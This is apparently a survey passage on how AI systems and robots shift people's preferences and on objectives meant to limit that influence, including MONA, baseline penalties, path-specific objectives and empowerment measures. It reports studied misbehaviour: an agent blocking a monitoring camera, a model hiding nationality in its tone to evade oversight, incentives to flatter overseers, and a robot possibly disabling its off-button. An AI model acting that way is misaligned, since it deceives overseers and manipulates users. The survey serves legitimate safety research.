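Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. For each one, the last column of the table shows for which of three people, Bob, Diana and Derek, the machine's best plan is to do nothing throughout. This assumes that Bob starts in his natural state, Diana starts tired, Derek starts ambitious, and the machine has more than two steps.

| Objective | What the machine maximises | Influence it can reward | Does nothing for |
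|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person's state at that step | Making people easier to please | Derek |
| Final reward | The score of every step from the person's state at the end | Winning approval by the end, by any means | Nobody |
| Initial reward | The score of every step from the person's state at the start | Lock-in, or a change the person comes to hate | Bob, Diana |
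| Natural shifts reward | Scores from the states the person would have been in without the machine | Pushing Derek into poetry | Bob, Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave the person's changes as they would have been | None, even if it would help | Bob, Diana, Derek |
| Myopic reward | The next step's score from the person's current state | Influence that pays off at once | Bob, Diana |
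| Privileged reward | The score of every step from one state that the designer picks | Whatever suits the chosen state | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | A plan that no reachable state rates below doing nothing, with no gain left that would be free for the others | Only influence acceptable in every state | Bob, Diana, Derek |

Some of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period roughly maximise real-time reward, because people click according to their state at the time. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closer to maximising final reward, which rewards flattering the rater. Final reward is the most permissive of the eight. It favours influencing Bob even with only one step, because he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he gives his verdict. Derek's assistant makes him write until the last step and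 then lets him stop, apparently so that he is ambitious again when he looks back.

The natural shifts objective accounts for how people's views would develop without a machine. But Derek would have stayed ambitious on his own, so his assistant still pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective prevents this by ruling out any plan that makes a person change differently than they would have on their own. This also rules out most of what a tutor or a rehabilitation robot is for. In most of the examples, the only option left is to do nothing.

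ParetoUD is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues for allowing good influence without having to define it. The letters UD stand for *unambiguous desirability*, which a policy π has if

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under doing nothing, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD requires a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning that no other policy could raise the total for one state without lowering it for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking, and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but in every state Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. The machine may therefore encourage either career.

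The test extends an idea from debates about nudging, in which institutions steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob, once influenced, would say that he is better off. Richard Pettigrew's stricter condition, that people must approve both before and after the nudge, protects Bob.

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always meets the standard. That reason is not quite right, since doing nothing always passes the first test but fails the second in Taylor's case, where encouraging either career is better in every state. Their practical worry is still serious, because a plan must be acceptable to the person in every state they could reach, and this becomes less likely as the number of states grows.

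Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives fails in some cases, either by rewarding influence that people would object to or by ruling out too much. A privileged reward would work if the designer picked the right state, but picking it is the original problem. The examples are invented and very simple, so they prove that failures are possible but don't show how common they would be. In these examples, the designer is assumed to know already what the person would want in every state, so better data about people wouldn't remove the difficulty.

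Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help others whose preferences are changing, usually in ways that seem acceptable, without a theory of what would be best. Economists have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement, yet societies still make collective decisions. A machine might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without a definition of the optimal one. This aim is plausible, but a planner lacks some advantages of human helpers. A physiotherapist, for example, works under professional rules and has to answer for mistakes. A planner searching for the highest score may find ways of changing a patient that no physiotherapist would consider, so designers would have to specify in advance what is unacceptable.

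### Choosing for someone who will change

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can choose rationally between lives that would give them different values. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, reviews this debate and formal models of how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues discuss Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argues that some decisions change the basis on which a person would judge them. Pettigrew is more hopeful and proposes that people act on a weighted average of the preferences of their past, present and future selves.

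A designer could give influenced Bob's scores a weight w and natural Bob's scores a weight 1 − w, and use this average for every step. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory then scores 200w − 100, and doing nothing scores 10 − 110w, so the system influences him if w is above 110/310, or about 35%. Equal weights would therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though they may sound fair. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who sets new weights at every decision could end up with plans that contradict one another.

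Another response is to consider what underlies people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, argues against treating human preferences as the basic standard for AI. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements vary over time and concludes that the right response depends on why they vary. If someone's later answers reflect a better-formed view, an AI system should follow them. If the person has stopped considering all the information, it may be better to keep to the earlier answers. This fits the contrast between Bob and Diana, but a robot would have to know both how and how much a person's preferences changed.

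Kanwal and Tran accept that machines will shape preferences and try to limit how they do so. They would have a machine maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One concerns conflict between layers of preference, which run from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A machine shouldn't satisfy a want in a way that keeps that want in conflict with the person's deeper commitments. Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back at the end, not wish that a readily available alternative had happened instead. Influenced Bob would pass this test easily, because the test has the same weakness as final reward. The proposal therefore relies on its other constraints, including the caps on how far preferences may shift, to protect people like him.

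The problem also arises for whole populations. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that hold people closely to their past preferences will fit a changing world less and less well. A robot that locks in one person's habits may do limited harm, but if millions of people use robots with the same objective, those robots could slow changes that a society would otherwise have made.

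### A robot that helps someone recover

An example with invented figures shows what two of the objectives would mean for a home robot. A woman is recovering from a knee injury. Each day, the robot can either coach her through her exercises or fetch whatever she needs so she can stay in her chair. She starts out determined. For simplicity, one day of being waited on makes her content with it, and one day of coaching makes her determined again.

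| Her state | Robot coaches her | Robot fetches things |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to walk unaided | 4 | 1 |
| Content to be waited on | −5 | 8 |

With real-time reward, 30 days of coaching are worth 30 × 4 = 120 points and 30 days of fetching are worth 1 + 29 × 8 = 233, so the robot fetches every day. By her own daily ratings, she is happier than she would have been with coaching, but she never gets back to walking.

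With initial reward, every day is scored by what she wanted on the first day, when she was determined. Coaching is still worth 120, but fetching is now worth only 30, so the robot coaches her every day. This is probably much better if she only needs help to get through a discouraging week. But if she decides in the third week, after careful thought, that she would rather walk with a stick and spend the time with her grandchildren, the robot still goes by what she wanted on the first day. If it could predict that a talk with her doctor would lead her to this decision, it would even have a reason to schedule her exercises at the time of the appointment.

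Neither objective distinguishes between her giving up and her sensibly changing her mind. A human carer would probably ask her whether she was in pain, had lost confidence or had found something she cared about more.

### Wants, expectations and abilities

After a month of being waited on, the woman might refuse her exercises because her leg has become too weak to do them, because she expects them to hurt or to fail, or because she no longer cares much about walking. Only the last of these is a change in what she wants, but a robot that sees only her refusal can't tell which reason she has.

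Carroll and colleagues use θ for both what a person expects and what they want, because the usual methods of learning preferences confuse the two. For example, a program that infers goals from behaviour may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of preference, but think that separating the two will be very hard in practice. Kanwal and Tran's model has one variable for preferences and another for beliefs about the world. In that model, a person's strength and skill would be part of the physical state.

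The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Exercise can restore strength, and accurate information can correct a false expectation. A designer can also score outcomes by what the woman would choose if she knew the facts, which removes the robot's incentive to deceive her. But if she knows all the facts and wants something different from before, these remedies don't settle whether the robot should serve her earlier or later preferences.

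Most of the evidence from driving concerns what people expect the car to do. A commuter who correctly expects the car to yield may cut in more often, even though she still wants to get to work on time without a crash, as she always did. Engineers could test this by telling her that the car no longer yields. If she immediately becomes careful again, the car had changed what she expected.

Cooperation stayed low in the experiment by Shirado and colleagues even though the players knew that the automatic steering was off, so a false belief about the cars can't easily explain it. The players may have come to care less about being fair, or they may have stopped expecting fairness from each other, and the experiment can't show which.

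## Ways to limit influence through the objective

Engineers can limit a robot's influence without deciding whose preferences it should serve. They can shorten its planning horizon, penalise changes in people, ignore reward that comes from changing them, or reward the robot for leaving people able to pursue many goals. All four methods change how the robot scores its plans, whereas a cap on changes in φ rules out any plan that exceeds it, regardless of score.

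### Shorter planning horizons

A robot that plans n encounters ahead chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where rᵢ is its reward in encounter i. A change in a person that pays off only after encounter n adds nothing to this total.

Suppose the merging car can frighten the commuter by cutting in very close. This costs the car 4 points on the first morning, because it has to brake hard afterwards, but she then gives way sooner and the car gains an extra point in every later merge. Over n merges, frightening her changes the car's total by

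(n − 1) − 4

A car that plans four merges ahead merges normally because it would lose a point by frightening her, but a car that plans 20 ahead would gain 15 points by frightening her.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a machine that maximises a person's satisfaction as they feel it at each step, where the person can change only once and permanently. If the person's average satisfaction after the change would be clearly higher than the best the machine could achieve without it, a machine with a long enough horizon always does better by causing the change. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

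However, a short horizon can leave out the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a recommender system a click today but makes people trust its recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The same problem arises with the commuter who came to treat frequent nudges as a bluff. A car that plans one merge at a time keeps nudging until she changes permanently, while one that plans for all 20 merges gets more reward by nudging only every other morning. Here the shorter horizon causes the lasting change, because the car doesn't plan far enough ahead to avoid it.

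Shortening the planning horizon also doesn't prevent influence that the objective rewards immediately. BAIT, the controller for repeated merges, plans only five seconds ahead, but its influence mode directly rewards keeping the driver unsure.

### Training that restores the long horizon

A controller that looks only a few seconds ahead can still behave as if it planned for months, depending on how engineers train and select it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it. To test whether such incentives stay hidden, they had an agent play each round of a game against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate.

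With ordinary training, agents almost never cooperated. They often did under population-based training, which here meant training many agents side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, although each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the selection took place, so the method copied them. Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before, and so tends to see good results when it cooperates.

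A car company could accidentally recreate this experiment by trying ten versions of its merging software on the same roads for a month and keeping the one that merges fastest. Even if each version plans only five seconds ahead, one that happens to frighten commuters into giving way will have an advantage by the end of the month.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that the benefits of each agent's actions go to the next one. For cars, this would mean assigning each version to different commuters every morning. In the game, context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Engineers who rely on a short horizon therefore need to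 check the behaviour of the finished system as well as the horizon in its code.

### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of looking ahead without a long horizon. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An engineer overseeing the merging car might approve of a gentle nudge and disapprove of cutting in close, based on how each would probably affect drivers over a month. The car would then take long-term effects into account only as far as the engineer foresees them.

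The original MONA study included a test in a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the original study, an ordinarily trained agent tampered in this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never tampered and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

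Perfect approval is unrealistic, so Heath replaced it with the output of a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent still never tampered but did the task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the low success rate may mostly reflect too little training. For the same reason, it is unclear whether tampering would return with more training.

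The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a language model that summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out each applicant's nationality. When they based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the summaries, the first model learned to convey nationality through its tone. Likewise, an engineer overseeing the car would have to judge nudges in advance, without using records of how the commuter changed. But if the engineer wrongly expects nudges to have no lasting effect, nothing in the car's training will correct the mistake.

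MONA also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, for example by flattery. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

### Penalising departure from a baseline

A designer can keep a long horizon and lower a plan's score when it moves people away from some reference point. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for a system that chooses what content to show people. The system maximises the expected total, over all steps t, of

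r(xₜ, uₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ, u₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ, uₜ′)

Each r scores the same item, xₜ, which the person picked from what the system showed them. The first term uses the person's preferences at that moment, uₜ, and the second uses their initial preferences, u₀. The third uses uₜ′, the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two terms count. If the system leads someone to like material they would otherwise have disliked, the first term rises but the other two fall.

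The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they had certain tastes, so that changing their tastes paid off. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories, with equal weights for the three terms:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
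| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but people would have scored its choices at about zero by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised system's higher sum is unsurprising, because the system had learned to maximise that sum.

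A real designer can't observe people's preferences or try out every policy on them, so the researchers also trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices. The penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised version. The learned model ranked the two versions correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised version's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. All the users in this study were simulated, in a setting the researchers had built to reward manipulation.

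### Three baselines for one commuter

The verdict on a plan can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose the commuter has just moved to the city and lets in 50% of the vehicles that try to merge in front of her. Without the automated car, she would get used to the road and let in 70% after a month. The company also has an older, very cautious car with a good safety record, and a month of meeting that car would bring her down to 30%. The table shows how far each of three plans for the new car would move her from each baseline, in percentage points:

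| New car's plan | Vehicles she lets in after a month | From her initial state | From no robot | From the older car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge often | 70% | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Nudge sometimes | 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always wait | 30% | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Each of the three plans gets a perfect score on one baseline. Frequent nudging ranks first and waiting ranks last under the no-robot baseline, and the order is reversed under the older-car baseline.

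Her initial state is the easiest baseline to measure. But using it penalises the car for any change in her, including one she would have made anyway, and rewards it for preventing her from becoming more considerate.

For the no-robot baseline, engineers could use data from similar commuters who never meet an automated car to estimate how she would have developed. They also need a measure that exists without the car. Her φ, meaning what she expects this car to do, is undefined if she has never met it, so the example uses how often she lets in vehicles of any kind.

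Engineers can use an existing robot with a good record, such as an older self-driving car, as the baseline. They can observe its influence by assigning some commuters to the old car and others to the new one. But this baseline treats the old car's influence as acceptable. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, cars that always yield make drivers aggressive. If the old car always yields, the baseline would penalise a new car for making drivers less aggressive. Engineers also can't use the random baseline from the recommender study, because a car that drives at random is dangerous.

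### Ignoring reward that comes from changing people

A penalty gives the robot a reason to keep people near the baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the robot's reason to change them in either direction. They start by tracing how an action leads to reward. When the merging car cuts in close, it can earn reward along two causal paths:

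- Cutting in → the car reaches its lane this morning → reward
- Cutting in → the commuter comes to fear the car → she gives way on later mornings → reward

The method counts only the first path. It scores each action a as

expected total of r, if the car does a but φ develops as it would have after a default action ā

Suppose the default is a normal merge. Frightening the commuter lost the car 4 points immediately and gained it 19 over the next 19 merges. In the new calculation, she is no more afraid on those mornings than after a normal merge, so the car doesn't gain the 19 points. Frightening her now scores −4, so the car merges normally.

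In the simplest test of the method, a robot fetches an ice cream. If it takes the long way, the ice cream melts and the reward is 1. The short way has a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it sees no benefit in pushing and goes the long way.

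But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a strength, because the agent adapts to what has happened. For the merging car, this adaptation is also a weakness. Suppose an ordinary nudge earns 2 points today and slightly frightens the commuter as a side effect. The car nudges every morning to earn the 2 points, and her fear builds up. Each morning it also plans to benefit from the fear she already has. The method has removed the car's incentive to frighten her, but after a month she may be just as frightened as she would have been without it.

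The method is therefore safe only if the part of the person it protects is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. A commuter's expectations of a car probably aren't stable, because she forms them from what the car does.

Path-specific training had the same limitation in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Users in this simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat.

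Engineers also have to decide which path to cut. If they cut the path through the commuter's current strategy z as well as the one through φ, the car will plan as if she can't react to a nudge. They then need to estimate how φ would have developed after the default action. They generally can't determine this over several steps from experiments alone, so they also need a simulation and extra assumptions about cause and effect.

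A path-specific score that ignores the path through φ also ignores losses that come through it. In the example of ten merges under a safety cap, yielding today makes the driver bolder, which adds risk on later mornings, and the score would leave out that added risk. A safety constraint would still have to use the best prediction of how the driver will actually change.

### Rewarding what people are able to do

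Another approach rewards a robot for what people could achieve, whatever they happen to want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a term to the robot's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c × empowerment of the person

*Empowerment* is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach through their own actions, and c is its weight.

In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person on a grid, and a robot had to move the blocks without knowing where the person wanted to go. A robot that tried to infer the goal, treating every square as a possibility, succeeded in half the trials and sometimes put a block on the goal square. The empowerment robot, which ignored the person's goal, always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.3 when goal inference worked. When the inferring robot had a correct list of two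 possible goals, it also always succeeded and was faster, so ignoring people's goals helps mainly when a robot can't identify them reliably.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, develop the idea to cover people's mistakes and groups of people. Their measure has three main parts:

1. V_h(s, g) is the probability that person h achieves goal g from state s, given how the robot and other people are likely to behave. Goals that take longer count for less.
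2. W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g, is the person's power, measured in bits.
3. U(s) = −(Σ 2^(−ξ W_h(s)))^η, summed over all people h, is the robot's reward.

The robot then favours actions that lead to a high total of U over time. It doesn't always pick the one with the highest total, in case the measure has missed something important.

The experiment used ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. The measure therefore favours a few outcomes that a person can reliably choose over more outcomes that depend on chance.

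Setting ξ to 1 protects a person's last choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum in the third formula is ½ + ½ = 1. If one drops to 0 bits, her term alone is 1, so the sum is greater than 1 however much power the other person gains. Setting η slightly above 1 discourages the robot from trading people's power today for more power later.

This objective also favours predictable robots. In the 2025 model, people plan for the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, so the robot scores higher if it rules out some actions in advance. For example, a merging car might commit to never cutting in when the gap is smaller than a fixed size. The entropy bonus has the opposite effect because it rewards cars that are hard for drivers to predict.

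The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told what the person wanted.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the formulas from explicit requirements, such as a requirement that the total should rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. The designer now supplies the model of how people behave, which can include how they adapt to the robot's past actions, so the measure could include a commuter's φ. The paper reports no new experiments and lists several unwelcome possibilities. For example, a robot might encourage false beliefs about other people if those beliefs helped everyone coordinate, or disable a button that would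 permanently destroy it.

The measure may also do little to prevent dependence. If a robot fetches everything for the woman recovering from a knee injury, she can achieve many goals easily, so the measure may give little weight to her losing the ability to walk. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it had a small chance of failing at any time. Her own strength would then count for more, because she might need it.

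### Power near a robot arm

Over a few seconds, engineers could calculate this measure for a person sharing a table with a robot arm. On a table with two mugs and two bottles, the four possible goals might be to pick up each object within five seconds. For each goal, a computer would simulate the person's reach many times against the arm's planned path and count how often it succeeded. If each object is reachable 95% of the time, her power is

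log₂(4 × 0.95²) = 1.85 bits

If the arm stops in front of the bottles and her chance of reaching each falls to 20%, her power drops to

log₂(2 × 0.95² + 2 × 0.2²) = 0.91 bits

Doing this over a month is much harder. The engineers would need a list of everything she might want to do and a model of how her skills, habits and fears affect her chances. If they left "walk without help" off the list, the robot could let her lose that ability with no drop in its reward. The method doesn't require guessing what she wants, but whoever writes the list still decides which abilities matter.

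It also matters whose power the objective counts. A commuter who learns to push in can reach more of her own goals, but she makes it harder for the drivers around her to reach theirs. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase one user's empowerment on grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27–96% of the grids, compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The reward U would discourage such reductions, but only for people the designers include in the model.

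A person's calculated power may also differ from how much control they feel. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a joystick to pick up objects with a seven-jointed robot arm and set the amount of automatic help with a dial. More automatic help weakened their sense of control. An assistive arm could therefore let someone pick up more objects while making them feel less responsible for doing it.

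### What each method needs to know

The four methods require different knowledge about the person:

| Method | What designers must know about the person | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | How she reacts within the horizon; with MONA, the overseer must also foresee lasting effects | Games, grids, a simulated recommender and language models |
| Baseline penalty | How she changes under the robot's plan, and how she would have changed under the baseline | A simulated recommender |
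| Path-specific objective | Which part of her to protect, and how it would develop after the default action | A toy problem with three actions and a simulated recommender |
| Human power | Her possible goals, and how well she could achieve each one | Grids; a simplified version with people steering a simulated lander |

An objective with a short horizon requires the least information, but only because it ignores slow changes. An objective based on human power can account for them. Designers don't have to predict a person's preferences or choose a reference course for her development, but they do need a broad model of what she could do.

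None of these studies tested its method on a physical robot as a way to limit lasting influence. Physical robots often plan only a few seconds ahead, as BAIT did on its test vehicle, but engineers usually do this to save computation. The vehicle's trial didn't measure whether the driver's habits changed afterwards. Of the other three methods, human power would probably be the easiest to try on a physical robot arm, because researchers could check the calculation by asking people to reach for each object. A fair test of a baseline penalty would need a comparison group and weeks of encounters.
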